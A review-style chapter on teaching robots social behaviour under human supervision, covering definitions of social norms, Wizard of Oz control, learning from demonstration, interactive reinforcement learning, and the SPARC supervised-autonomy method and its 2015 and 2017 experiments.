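# Teaching robots social norms under human supervision: the supervised autonomy paradigm and its limits

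## Social norms, supervision and earlier ways of teaching robots

In supervised autonomy, a robot chooses its own actions while a human supervisor watches and can stop or replace any of them. Researchers in human-robot interaction use it, among other things, to teach robots social behaviour, such as when to speak to a child, when to help and when to keep quiet. The best-documented method is SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies), which a group at the University of Plymouth introduced in 2015. Under SPARC, the robot learns from the supervisor's choices and proposes actions, and the supervisor can veto each one before the robot carries it out. The aim is to let someone who knows the work, such as a teacher or therapist, teach the robot how to behave without writing a program or exposing the public to the robot's mistakes while it learns.

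*Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* (Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2019) includes a log of one minute of a robot's training in a Plymouth primary school, which shows the kind of decisions a supervisor makes. A child aged between 8 and 10, the 23rd to take part in the training, sits at a large touchscreen across from a NAO, a small humanoid robot, and plays a game of dragging animals to their food before they starve. An adult sits out of the child's view with a tablet that shows the same game and has buttons for the robot's actions. About twenty seconds in, the child's snake eats a bird and then touches some wheat, which snakes do not eat. The robot proposes to congratulate the child, and the adult stops it. Three seconds later she has the robot slide a dragonfly towards a fly, as a hint. The child tries the dragonfly on an apple instead, fails,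 and tries again. The robot proposes a word of encouragement, and the adult presses "wait". Over the whole minute the robot makes eight proposals. The adult confirms two, answers four with "wait" and replaces two with a hint of her own.

During that minute, the adult was correcting the robot's tact, and the standard she applied is usually called a social norm. Neither a misplaced "well done" nor silence would have put anyone in danger.

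### What counts as a social norm

Roughly, a social norm is a shared expectation in a group about what people should do in a situation, upheld by approval and disapproval. A stricter account comes from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*. Take a rule of behaviour $R$, a type of situation $S$ and a population $P$. Then $R$ is a social norm in $P$ if a sufficiently large subset of $P$ consists of people who

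- know that $R$ exists and applies to situations of type $S$; and
- prefer to conform to $R$ in those situations, on condition that they believe (a) that enough others conform to it and (b) that enough others expect them to conform.

Bicchieri calls belief (a) an empirical expectation and belief (b) a normative one. Some people comply only if, in addition to (b), they believe that the others want them to conform and may reward or punish them. She restricts the term "social norm" to informal rules, which excludes laws and written regulations. A norm exists when enough people have the conditional preference, but a population follows it only when enough of those people believe that the conditions hold, so a norm can exist while nobody obeys it.

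A further clause narrows the definition considerably by requiring $S$ to be a mixed-motive game, in which people's interests partly conflict but all of them could gain by cooperating. Bicchieri's example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing. A player who cares only about the money defects whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. A norm follower ranks the outcomes differently, putting mutual cooperation first, then mutual defection, then defecting alone, and cooperating alone last. Her best move now depends on what she expects the other player to do. The norm has turned a conflict into a coordination problem, and players follow it only while they expect others to do the same. Pupils who let one another finish speaking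 are an everyday example. Each would like to talk first, but all of them hear more if they take turns, and a child who finds everybody else shouting will soon shout too.

By this standard, some of what the supervisor corrected on her tablet was not a social norm. Well-timed praise requires no sacrifice from her, and Bicchieri counts even the rules of etiquette as conventions, like traffic rules, because people who follow them mostly want to do as others do. Robotics papers tend to use "social" more loosely; Senft and colleagues include encouraging a child among the robot's social prompts. The looser sense is good enough for describing how the teaching works, but the strict account locates norms in what people expect of each other, which distinguishes them from safety rules and preferences.

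Safety rules exist to prevent harm. In Bicchieri's example, people ought to drive on the side of the road that everyone else uses because otherwise they risk killing someone or dying themselves. She calls this "ought" prudential because it tells a person with a certain goal how to achieve it, whereas a rule of equal shares imposes a duty to be fair. The driving rule still depends on what other drivers do, but many of a robot's safety rules don't depend on how others behave. A limit on how fast a robot's arm may move near a child's face would help protect the child even if nobody in the room had heard of the limit.

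People can hold a preference without expecting others to share it. They brush their teeth in the morning whether or not they expect their neighbours to, so a habit that nearly everyone shares can still fail to be a norm. Under the definition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a norm sets a standard of correctness that applies beyond the present situation and regardless of what an individual likes. A personal normative belief, which is a person's view of what people ought to do, falls between a preference and a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011, revised 2023) distinguishes this belief from a normative expectation, which is a person's view of what others think people ought to do, and reports that often only the expectation affects behaviour. A supervisor who vetoes effusive praise may be acting on what the school expects, on a conviction about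 teaching or on her own taste, but the robot receives the same veto in each case.

Bicchieri also warns against inferring norms from behaviour alone, and her warning applies to machines that learn by watching. Many norms forbid something, such as staring at passers-by or touching people you barely know while talking to them. When everyone obeys such a norm, an observer cannot tell whether the act is absent because the norm forbids it or because nobody thought of doing it. She cites Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended a leaking roof at night so that no neighbour could put them under an obligation by offering help. The norm of reciprocity explains why they worked at night, although nobody in the example complies with it.

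People follow norms without much thought. Bicchieri describes a "heuristic route" in which a person matches the present situation to remembered ones, which brings to mind the behaviour that seems normal for that kind of situation. If she is right, a good teacher may behave well with children every day and still be unable to tell an engineer the rules behind that behaviour. This is one reason to have robots learn from what experts do.

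### States, actions and degrees of autonomy

Engineers describe the robot's side of the scene with a few terms. The *state* is the situation as the robot has it, in numbers. In the food game this was a list of 210 values between 0 and 1, for such things as each animal's energy, the distances between items and the time since the child or the robot last touched something. An *action* is something that the robot can do. Senft and colleagues gave theirs 655, among them congratulating the child, repeating the rules and moving a particular animal closer to a particular food. The *policy* is the rule, programmed or learned, that tells the robot which action to take in which situation. In symbols it is a function from states to actions, with waiting as a further option:

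$$\pi : [0,1]^{210} \to \{a_1, \dots, a_{655}, \text{wait}\}$$

That function includes neither reasons nor anything the 210 numbers leave out. If no number encodes a child's sigh, the sigh cannot change the robot's choice, even if the supervisor hears it clearly.

Human involvement ranges from teleoperation, in which an operator at a console controls the robot's movements, to full autonomy, in which the robot needs no human intervention. *Robotic Supervised Autonomy* (Li, 2019) places supervised autonomy between the two and divides it into four levels. At the lowest level, a human sets a goal and the robot regulates only itself. At the second, the robot does entry-level tasks such as grasping an object, where the rule is simple and the robot can measure whether it succeeded, and a person watches it constantly. At the third, the robot does specialist work, still under constant watch. At the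 fourth, the robot is as reliable as a human expert, works alone and consults a person when it judges that necessary.

Tutoring counts as specialist work on this scale, even when the robot speaks only in short sentences, because the robot cannot measure whether its encouragement was welcome. The highest level also loosens supervision, since the human waits for the robot to ask for help, and a robot that has misread a child without noticing will not ask. In the Plymouth classrooms, the supervisor could step in at any time without waiting for the robot to ask.

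Li argues for keeping a human supervisor because expert opinion remains the gold standard for complicated work, though he concedes that experts can disagree, for instance over a surgical operation. He adds that guiding a robot takes more than an emergency stop. The food game supports this point, since a stop button would have prevented the ill-timed praise but could not have produced the hint with the dragonfly.

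### Scripts and hidden operators

The most direct way to give a robot social norms is to write them down. A programmer lists the robot's utterances and gestures in advance, along with people's likely replies and the robot's next move after each. Choregraphe, a drag-and-drop program for the humanoid robot Pepper, is a common tool for this. Rietz, Sutherland and colleagues (2021), in *WoZ4U*, call it a poor fit for experiments in which the robot must react quickly to a participant's sometimes unpredictable behaviour. Children often behave unpredictably. Some of those in Plymouth waited on purpose during the game, and others played at a hectic pace. A script needs a branch for every such case, so the number of possible paths grows quickly. With four possible reactions at each step, an exchange of six steps has 4,096 paths.

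Scripts also put an engineer between the expert and the robot. For example, a therapist explains what she wants, the engineer codes his understanding of it, and she watches the result and talks to him again. Participatory design, in which domain experts help design the machine they will work with, was meant to narrow this gap. According to *LEADOR* (Winkle and Senft, 2021), participatory design typically stops after the early phases of a project. Engineers then hardcode the behaviour, or a human operator keeps controlling the robot, which rarely becomes autonomous.

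That second outcome usually takes the form of a Wizard of Oz system, in which a hidden human, the "wizard", operates the robot so that it seems to act on its own. The technique comes from research on human-computer interaction, where people used it to try out systems more intelligent than anyone could yet build. It works for a social robot from the first day because the wizard supplies human speech recognition and judgement. Rietz and colleagues built a general Wizard of Oz interface for the Pepper robot, in which one key can trigger a sentence and a gesture together, so that the wizard has less to do at once.

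In a Wizard of Oz system, though, the robot learns nothing from its sessions, so it needs a wizard as much in the hundredth as in the first. Such trials also make it hard to tell the operator's abilities from the robot's. In 2012, Laurel Riek reviewed 54 Wizard of Oz experiments from the preceding decade or so and found that 90.7% limited what the wizard could make the robot do, but only 11% limited what the wizard could recognise. Without the second limit, a wizard can respond to a mumbled word or a worried look that the robot's own software would miss, and the trial then provides little evidence of how the robot would perform alone.

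Wizards make mistakes as well. In Riek's sample, two of the 54 experiments (3.7%) reported measuring wizard error, and 5.4% reported training the wizard beforehand. Some teams may have trained their wizards without mentioning it. Even so, the behaviour used as the model of a good social robot often came from an operator whose reliability readers could not check. Only 24.1% of the papers reported using the technique iteratively, as a step in developing the robot. Most used it to study how people respond to a robot already in its final form.

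### Learning from recordings

Each Wizard-of-Oz session produces a log that can serve as training data. Learning from demonstration is a family of methods in which a robot derives its policy from examples that a human provides. In the classical industrial version, a worker guides the robot's arm through a movement by hand, in a workplace where the same movement has the same effect each time. Once the robot has learned the skill, the worker usually stops supervising it.

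Examples for teaching robots social behaviour have come from people interacting with each other and from wizards controlling robots. Liu, Glas, Kanda and Ishiguro (2016) recorded human interactions and used machine learning to turn the recordings into robot behaviour. Knox, Spaulding and Breazeal (2014, 2016) and Sequeira and colleagues (2016) used the choices a wizard made while controlling a robot. The wizard's data have a practical advantage because the wizard picks from actions the robot can perform, whereas a shrug or a half-smile between two people may have no counterpart on a robot with a rigid face.

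Either way the procedure has the same outline. The researchers collect $n$ pairs of a situation and the action that a human took in it,

$$D = \{(s_1, a_1), (s_2, a_2), \dots, (s_n, a_n)\}$$

and an algorithm then looks for a policy $\pi$ that reproduces the human's choices, so that $\pi(s_i) = a_i$ for as many of the pairs as possible, and that also gives sensible answers in situations close to the recorded ones. This learning is "offline": it happens after the recording is over and away from the people concerned. The robot makes no experiments on anybody while the data come in, because a human chose every action in the log.

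Senft and colleagues criticise these methods as rigid, because a fixed set of data yields a fixed policy. If a robot trained in this way congratulates children a little too early, a teacher who notices cannot correct it by the next day. Somebody has to record new examples, and a specialist has to interpret them and run the training again. Although the teacher's expertise went into the data, only technicians can revise the resulting policy.

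A log of good behaviour also lacks examples of forbidden acts. A considerate wizard never makes the robot interrupt a child, so the log contains no interruptions labelled "wrong", and the algorithm has to infer the prohibition from their absence. This matters most after the wizard has gone, when a small mistake by the robot can lead to a situation that the wizard never faced and the data do not cover. Researchers call such a difference between the situations of training and those of use *distribution shift*. Li similarly objects that deep learning in robotics needs large amounts of data, which robots seldom have, and works poorly when the data change.

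### Rewards from a watching human

Another line of work leaves the human in place while the robot learns. It builds on reinforcement learning, in which a robot acts, receives a number (the *reward*) for the result and adjusts its policy so as to collect more reward over time. Formally, it tries to maximise the expected value of

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. In a board game the rules supply the reward. No rule supplies one for tact, and in *interactive* reinforcement learning a person does so instead, by telling the learner while it runs whether it has just done well or badly. Thomaz and Breazeal published an influential study of such teaching in 2008.

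TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone presented in 2009, relies on the person more heavily still. Instead of adding up rewards over the future, the learner takes the trainer's approval or disapproval as a complete verdict on the action, on the assumption that a human who judges an action has already considered where it leads. The learner estimates a function $\hat{H}(s,a)$, the reward that this trainer would give for action $a$ in situation $s$, and then does whatever it expects the trainer to like best:

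$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \hat{H}(s,a)$$

People can teach through interactive reinforcement learning without programming skills. With an active teacher, the learner also improves faster and performs better in the end. The teacher gets a sense of what the learner has and has not grasped, which makes its behaviour easier to predict. Senft and colleagues accept these advantages, but argued in 2019 that the method had succeeded mostly in simple, predictable settings where failures had minor consequences. Their examples included work by Thomaz and Breazeal and by Knox and Stone.

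A trainer who teaches a robot through rewards judges each action after the robot has taken it, so she can mark a tactless remark to a child as bad only after the child has heard it. Some forms of interactive learning reduce this problem by letting the human give demonstrations and corrections as well as rewards, as Chernova and Veloso did in 2009. A correction that arrives early enough can stop a mistake before it affects anyone. Senft and colleagues judged that most of these methods still gave the human only limited control over what the robot did.

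### Why a robot cannot practise on people

Reinforcement learning needs exploration, because the learner has to try an action to find out whether it is any good. In one common method, the learner picks an action at random a fixed share of the time, such as one time in ten. This is harmless when a program learns chess by playing against itself, since it only loses some games. But a robot learning to tutor this way would try a random action on a child one time in ten, just to learn its effect.

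The usual remedy is a simulator, where a robot can make errors quickly and without harm. Senft and colleagues reject this for social tasks because no simulator comes close to reproducing the complexity of human behaviour, so the robot would have to explore among real people. Errors there are often irreversible, since a person who loses trust in a robot may never interact with it again. With children, the researchers also had to consider that errors could cause distress, annoyance and poorer learning. Exploration is slow too. At eight actions a minute, the rate of proposals in the log, trying 655 actions once each would take about 82 minutes and test each in only one situation.

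Learning by trial and error is harder to justify for a robot than for a person, even though people learn manners this way too. Bicchieri notes that a newcomer to a foreign country can learn its unwritten prohibitions only by trial and error, slowly and with many misunderstandings. But the newcomer already knows many other norms, so she rarely acts at random, and she bears much of the embarrassment herself. A robot that starts from nothing lacks this background, and the child bears all the consequences of its mistakes.

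The objection does have some force against requiring a robot to act perfectly. Human tutors regularly make mistakes like saying "well done" two seconds late, and a robot that could never risk such a mistake could hardly speak. Only unacceptable actions need to be ruled out, and many actions are acceptable without being ideal.

### Three parties and three requirements

Much work on teaching machines considers two parties, the human who teaches and the machine that learns. A supervised robot tutor adds a third, the child, and Senft and colleagues draw the arrangement as a triangle. In the *teaching interaction*, the supervisor selects and corrects the robot's actions. In the *application interaction*, the robot does its intended work with the child. On the third side of the triangle, the supervisor watches the child. The third party is whomever the robot serves, so in a hospital or a gym it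 would be a patient or a client.

The supervisor has more power than the child in this three-way interaction. The child's reactions reach the robot through its sensors and through the supervisor's interpretation of them, but only the supervisor has a "wait" button. The robot therefore learns her judgement of what suits the child. This hardly matters when she reads the child well, but if she misreads the child, the child has no direct way to teach the robot otherwise.

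Senft and colleagues derive three requirements from this situation for any method of teaching robots social behaviour among people. First, the robot's behaviour must be acceptable from the moment it starts learning. They take "acceptable" to mean socially and physically safe, even if not perfectly appropriate, so the late "well done" is allowed. Second, the robot must learn quickly, because every example takes up a real person's time. Third, people who are not roboticists must be able to teach it with little technical knowledge and without disrupting their normal routines.

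The first two requirements, acceptable behavior and learning, conflict. A robot that tries everything gathers information quickly but offends people in the process. If it does nothing, its behavior is acceptable but it learns nothing. A human operator can resolve this conflict by choosing the robot's actions. But unless the robot learns from her choices as she makes them, the result is either another Wizard of Oz system or a recording for specialists to process later. The third requirement rules out the recording, because schools and clinics don't have machine-learning engineers on site.

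The list does not include a limit on how much attention the teaching may demand of the supervisor, and its first item rests on the unstated assumption that someone present can tell acceptable behaviour from unacceptable in time. Senft and colleagues concluded that no existing method of robot learning met all three requirements. They had designed SPARC to meet them: the robot learns from each of the supervisor's choices as she makes it, and proposes its own actions to her before carrying them out.

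## 2015–2017: a robot that proposes actions to its supervisor

In 2012, Thill and colleagues proposed supervised autonomy for robots in autism therapy. Three years later, Senft, Baxter and colleagues, in *SPARC*, added learning to this arrangement. They wanted to spare therapists the work of choosing every one of a robot's actions by hand, as a Wizard of Oz operator must. Their method runs as a loop:

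1. The robot starts without a policy, so the supervisor selects its actions.
2. The robot stores each selected action as a demonstration, together with the state in which she chose it, and updates its policy.
3. At the next occasion to act, the robot proposes the action that its policy favours and shows the proposal to the supervisor.
4. She confirms the proposal, replaces it with another action or vetoes it. If she does nothing for a few seconds, the robot carries it out.
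5. The robot adds her response to its data, updates its policy again and goes back to step 3.

The few seconds in step 4 are the *correction window*, and letting them run out is *passive approval*. In the group's first two experiments, the robot proposed actions from the start, so its early proposals were little more than guesses. Neither experiment had a separate veto button. In 2015 the supervisor could reject a proposal by choosing "wait", one of the robot's four actions. In 2017 she could only override a proposal with a different command.

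The method saves labour through passive approval, since a supervisor who agrees with the robot does not have to do anything. Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2017), in *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, compare SPARC to predictive text on a phone, which suggests words and adapts to the user's habits while the user keeps full control of the message. The comparison fits the way SPARC learns, but predictive text waits for the user to choose a word, whereas SPARC carries out its proposed action if the supervisor does not respond within two seconds, even if the supervisor was just looking away.

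The robot therefore learns from the absence of a correction, which is ambiguous. In *SPARC*, a 2016 workshop paper, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues list three possible explanations: the supervisor supports the action, she reacted too slowly, or she did not want to interact. The robot treats all three as support. They argue that it can still learn efficiently, because a supervisor who lets a mistake through can steer the robot back afterwards. That is plausible for mistakes that later actions can repair.

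### Judging an action before it happens

In SPARC, the supervisor judges an action before the robot takes it, whereas a trainer who gives rewards judges it afterwards. If the robot is about to congratulate a child who has just given a wrong answer, the supervisor can replace the praise with a hint. The child then hears only the hint, and the robot learns which action the supervisor wanted, which is at least as informative as a reward.

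Some reward-based systems try to repair mistakes afterwards. In Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 version of interactive reinforcement learning, the robot tries to undo its last action after a negative reward. This works when a virtual robot has picked up the wrong spoon, but a robot can't undo a remark that a child has already heard.

Senft and colleagues also describe a shift from learning through the environment's response to learning the user's preferences. The method is safe to use around people because the supervisor can rule out an action without seeing it fail. But nobody finds out what a vetoed action would have done. Suppose a supervisor vetoes every prompt to a shy child because she believes the child dislikes being prompted. If she is wrong, neither she nor the robot will see the evidence, whereas a robot free to prompt the child occasionally might have revealed her mistake.

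In active learning, another family of methods, the robot decides when to ask for help. In a system Chernova and Veloso published in 2009, the robot estimates its confidence in its choice and requests a demonstration when that confidence is too low. This requires little attention from the human, but the robot does not ask when it is confident and wrong. Cakmak and Thomaz pointed out in 2012 that such a robot also takes control of the interaction by requesting examples regardless of what the person wants it to do, which can frustrate her. Under SPARC, the robot announces every action, including those it is sure of, so the supervisor has a chance to catch confident mistakes, but she has to look at every proposal.

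### How long the robot should wait

The length of the correction window is a compromise between two clocks. Let $w$ be the length of the window, $u$ the time for which an action stays useful after the robot proposes it, and $r$ the time the supervisor needs to read the proposal, compare it with what the child is doing and press a button. Passive approval works as intended only if

$$r < w < u.$$

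Suppose the robot proposes a word of praise that will stay useful for 5 seconds. The correction window is 3 seconds, and the supervisor needs 2 seconds to react. If she objects, her veto comes 1 second before the window closes. If she says nothing, the robot speaks after 3 seconds, while the praise will still be useful for another 2.

With a longer window of 6 seconds, the supervisor has plenty of time to think, but the praise she approves by silence comes a second too late. By then the child may be working on the next problem, or may have just got it wrong, in which case "well done" seems to refer to the error. The supervisor can prevent this by confirming the praise within the first 5 seconds, but then she has to press a button for good proposals as well as bad ones, so passive approval no longer saves her any work.

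If the window lasts only 1 second, her veto arrives a second after the robot has spoken. This leaves her slightly worse off than a trainer who can only judge actions afterwards, because the robot has already recorded her silence as approval.

Some actions have to happen too quickly for a supervisor to check them first. A laugh at a child's joke has to come within about a second, so if the supervisor needs 2 seconds to check it, the robot must either laugh unsupervised or not laugh at all.

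Two changes to the design could loosen the constraint. The first is for the robot to announce its plans earlier. If it says while the child is still moving a piece that it will praise a correct move, the supervisor can start judging before the moment for praise arrives. Even with a 6-second window, 2 seconds' notice would let the robot speak 4 seconds into the 5 available for praise. The drawback is that the supervisor approves an action for a situation that has not happened yet, and children do not always do what the robot predicts.

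The other is to make the window depend on the robot's confidence, so that a familiar action goes ahead quickly and a doubtful one waits longer. This would suit a robot whose confidence tracks its accuracy, but under SPARC confidence comes partly from passive approvals. If the supervisor misses the same mistake a few times, the robot's confidence in that action may rise and shorten the window, leaving her less time to catch it.

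### The 2015 experiment: a robot in the child's place

The first experiment imitated a therapy exercise in which an autistic child sorts pictures of faces on a touchscreen into happy and sad, with a robot as a partner. DREAM, a European project on robot-assisted therapy, funded the work. To keep the child's role the same for every supervisor, Senft and colleagues replaced the child with a second NAO robot, the "child-robot", which ran a simple model of a child's behaviour. They intended the model to reproduce some of the behaviour they had seen in children in a repeatable way, not to be realistic.

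The child-robot had two hidden quantities, each between −1 and 1, which drifted back to zero if nobody did anything. *Engagement* determined how often it made a move, and *motivation* determined how likely the move was to be correct. The supervised robot could influence both with four actions: prompting, positive feedback, negative feedback and waiting. A prompt raised engagement. Feedback that fitted the last move raised motivation, while other feedback could lower both quantities. Raising a quantity that was already high could make it drop sharply, and the child-robot would then complain aloud. A supervisor therefore could not succeed by praising and prompting all the time.

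The robot proposed an action two seconds after each move by the child-robot, or after five seconds in which nothing happened. The action's name appeared on the supervisor's screen with a three-second countdown, and the robot carried it out unless she objected before the countdown ended. Praise approved this way came five seconds after the move it was about, so an action that was useful for only five seconds after a move would have come just as it stopped being useful. The supervisor could not start an action herself between proposals.

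Ten members of a robotics research group, aged 21 to 44, acted as supervisors. Senft and colleagues chose them because Wizard of Oz operators are usually technically skilled. Each person supervised two robots for ten minutes each. One robot learned using a small neural network. After every decision, the program retrained the network on all the decisions that person had made so far. The other robot learned nothing and proposed one of the four actions at random, to represent a robot under ordinary Wizard of Oz control. Some participants began with the learning robot and others with the random one.

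The main measure of workload was the *intervention ratio*, the number of times the supervisor replaced the proposed action with another, divided by the total number of actions the robot carried out. The child-robot's score was its correct moves minus its incorrect ones. After each session, participants also rated how light the work had felt on a seven-point scale, with higher ratings meaning lighter work.

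| Order | Session | Robot | Intervention ratio | Child-robot's score | Lightness of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning robot first | 1 | Learning | 0.31 | 29.4 | 4.6 |
| Learning robot first | 2 | Random | 0.68 | 38.0 | 3.6 |
| Random robot first | 1 | Random | 0.50 | 24.3 | 3.8 |
| Random robot first | 2 | Learning | 0.46 | 34.8 | 5.4 |

In both sessions, the group with the learning robot intervened less: 31% against 50% in the first, and 46% against 68% in the second. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap in either session. The child-robot's scores were similar for both kinds of robot and depended mainly on practice, since everybody did better the second time. Senft and colleagues emphasise that the learning robot achieved the same performance with fewer interventions.

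Comparing each participant's two sessions gives a less clear result. Participants who went from the learning robot to the random one more than doubled their intervention ratio. Those who started with the random robot reduced theirs only from 0.50 to 0.46, a difference that could be chance. Practice may explain why the reduction was so small. By the second session, participants had worked out a strategy and may have become quicker to overrule proposals that did not fit it, which would have offset most of the benefit of the robot's learning.

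Workload ratings do not match the pattern of interventions either. People whose intervention ratio barely changed reported a clear improvement, from 3.8 to 5.4. Among those whose ratio more than doubled, the uncertainty range for the difference in ratings included zero. Some of the relief in the first group may have come from knowing the task better. Senft and colleagues therefore found only partial support for their hypothesis that fewer interventions make the work feel lighter.

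The random robot was also a weak baseline. It had four actions to choose from, so a supervisor who always wanted a particular one would have to overrule about 75% of its proposals. An ordinary Wizard of Oz robot proposes nothing, so its operator has to start every action but never has to stop a bad one before a countdown ends. The experiment shows that supervising a robot that learns takes fewer interventions than supervising one that guesses, but not how either compares with plain remote control.

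The experiment involved no children, so it could not show that the supervisors had taught the robot anything about them. The researchers had written the rules by which the child-robot reacted, and feedback was "right" if it matched those rules. They had also programmed the child-robot's engagement and motivation to produce moves and correct answers, so some correlation between these two quantities and its score was bound to appear. Senft and colleagues found a strong one ($r = 0.79$) and took it as support for the idea that a good supervisor improves a child's performance. The supervisors also had noisy estimates of engagement and motivation on their screens, which no therapist has for a real child. And the child-robot had no expectations about how a partner ought to behave, so it could not find badly timed praise patronising, only register it as a drop in a number.

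### The 2017 experiment: teaching a virtual robot to bake

The second experiment compared SPARC with Thomaz and Breazeal's interactive reinforcement learning in *Sophie's Kitchen*, the computer simulation they had used to test their method. In it, a person teaches a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie can move between a shelf, a table and an oven, and can pick up, drop or use five objects. She has to put a bowl on the table, add flour and eggs, mix them with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. This takes at least 28 actions in a world with more than 10,000 possible states. Some mistakes, such as putting the spoon in the oven, end the attempt and reset the kitchen.

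The original code was not available, so Senft and colleagues rebuilt the kitchen and gave both methods the same learning program. It kept a table of values $Q(s,a)$, one for each action $a$ in each state $s$, and the robot always chose the action with the highest value. After each step the program updated the value of the action taken:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s,a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

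Here $r$ is the reward, $\alpha$ sets how far one step can shift the value, and $\gamma$ discounts future rewards. Standard Q-learning uses the maximum value in the *next* state, so the reward for a finished cake gradually spreads back to the steps that led to it. Senft and colleagues used the present state instead to prevent this spread, so that anything the robot learned would come from the human's teaching.

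With interactive reinforcement learning, participants moved a slider to reward or punish what Sophie had just done. They could also click on an object in front of her to draw her attention to it, but clicking could not send her to another part of the kitchen. When she was unsure which object to use, she looked at several in turn. After a negative reward, she tried to undo her last action.

With SPARC, Sophie looked at the object or place she intended to use next and waited two seconds. A participant who disagreed clicked on something else, and Sophie did that instead. Nobody had to give rewards, because the program assigned them:

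$$r = \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if the participant chose the action} \\ 0.25 & \text{if the participant let it go ahead} \end{cases}$$

Passive approval thus counted for half as much as a command. A rejected proposal received no reward or penalty, so the robot kept no record of the refusal. It learned what to do in a given state, and avoided the refused action only because another action now had a higher value. Logs of good behaviour contain no examples of forbidden acts, and this version of SPARC only partly solves that problem. The supervisor prevented such acts during training, but the robot stored no prohibition that it could apply in a new state.

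By the same arithmetic, if a participant fails to notice a wrong action and lets it through, its value rises and the robot will tend to propose it again in that state. One command outweighs one oversight, but a mistake that has gone through many times can take several corrections to displace, depending on $\alpha$. Sophie could also get stuck in a loop, such as moving left and then right again, if the participant approved both moves. The participant then had to guide her out of it manually.

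Forty people from the university and the town took part, and most knew little about machine learning or robots. Half used interactive reinforcement learning for three sessions and then SPARC for three, and the other half did the reverse. In each session they taught Sophie for up to 25 minutes, stopping when they thought she was ready. She then baked alone, and her score was how many of the six main steps she completed.

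SPARC did much better than interactive reinforcement learning. In the first session, as Senft and colleagues had reported in 2016, the median performance was 6 out of 6 with SPARC and 0 with interactive reinforcement learning. The median teaching time was 9.0 minutes against 16.3, and the median number of failures during teaching was 3 against 9. People using SPARC also reported a lower workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire covering factors such as mental demand, effort and frustration. Those who started with SPARC averaged 8.95, and those who started with the other method averaged 12.9. Participants rated SPARC as less work whichever method they had tried first.

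The evidence that SPARC needs fewer inputs is weaker. In the first session, the median was 141 clicks with SPARC and 248 without it, and the 2016 paper reported a p-value of 0.048 for this difference, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. After the 2017 paper corrected for the number of comparisons, the difference remained significant only in the second and fourth of the six sessions.

The experiment also may not have represented interactive reinforcement learning well. Only 12.5% of participants taught Sophie the whole task through rewards, whereas 12 of 13 had succeeded in Thomaz and Breazeal's study. Senft and colleagues attribute the gap largely to the participants, since the earlier ones knew more about machine learning and many of the new ones did not reward correct actions consistently. But the program had changed too. Sophie no longer explored other actions with some probability,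 and the reward for a finished cake no longer spread back to earlier steps. The second change probably hurt interactive reinforcement learning more, because that method relies on rewards for results. The study makes a good case that novices teach better by choosing actions than by giving rewards, but the changes to the program may account for some of the difference it found.

Novices did not always succeed in teaching the robot with SPARC. Senft and colleagues count 79 successful trials. Forty people had three sessions each, so about a third of the 120 trials did not end with a robot that could bake the cake. In the first session, the median participant with SPARC also let Sophie reach a failure state three times, despite having full control over her actions. Senft and colleagues blame the interface, because people first had to work out what the robot's gaze meant and what a click would do.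 Some assumed that Sophie could plan, so they clicked on an object she could reach only in two steps and kept clicking when nothing happened. By their last session with SPARC, more than half of the participants in each group taught the task without any failures.

A robot's behaviour must be acceptable from the moment it starts learning. One of the researchers taught Sophie five times with each method, following the best possible strategy. With SPARC he never reached a failure and needed 36 seconds on average. He could not avoid failures with interactive reinforcement learning, averaging 3.2, because he could not stop the robot from trying things. SPARC therefore makes safe teaching possible, which rewards alone do not, but the supervisor has to know the system first, because a therapist still learning the interface would make her early mistakes on a patient.

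Of the 40 participants, 38 preferred SPARC. Half of all participants explained their preference in terms of control, though the question had not mentioned it. Ten found interactive reinforcement learning more natural, and one of them gave the reason that people learn faster from their mistakes. The successful trials with SPARC included 47 different ways of baking the cake, so the robot adapted to the person who taught it.

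Senft and colleagues argue that learning a table of values does more than recording the supervisor's choices would, because the table drops the loops from the demonstration and lets Sophie carry on from any state along the way. It also lets the supervisor stop giving commands once the proposals are good. In the study, 37.5% of participants watched Sophie complete the whole task without any commands before they sent her to the test.

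Sophie's kitchen had no third party who could be offended, bored or hurt. Baking also has a definite end, and the program can check whether the cake is in the oven, while tutoring has no such test. Timing was hardly a problem, because nothing else in the kitchen changed during the two seconds Sophie waited for a correction. An action that was right at the start of the window was still right at the end, so $u$ in the inequality above was unlimited. In tutoring, the child keeps acting while the supervisor decides, so an action can stop being right before she responds.

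### The predicted fall in workload

Senft and colleagues predicted from these results how SPARC would work with real people. The supervisor would work hard at first, because the robot would know nothing and she would have to choose most of its actions. She would intervene less as its proposals improved. The robot's behaviour would be appropriate and its performance high throughout, because she would make up for whatever it had not yet learned.

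The two experiments support parts of this. In 2015 the scores stayed up with fewer interventions, and in 2017 many participants handed over to Sophie by the end of a session. Neither experiment measured a fall in perceived workload as a robot learned. The 2017 paper cites the 2015 one for such a fall, but the 2015 participants rated their workload only once for each robot, at the end of the ten minutes. The logs showed that, after an initial period of exploration, people overruled the learning robot less often than the random one. The median teaching time with SPARC fell from one session to the next in 2017, from 9.0 minutes to 3.6 and then 2.5 in the group that used it first. But the robot was trained separately in each session, so the improvement came from people getting better at teaching.

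There were also reasons to expect weaker results in real interactions. The group's objection to training social robots in simulators also applies to the child-robot. The child-robot had only two hidden quantities and the supervised robot had only four actions, so a small network had a fair chance of learning a supervisor's habits within ten minutes. The robot that the group later used in schools had 655 actions, and a supervisor could demonstrate only a fraction of them.

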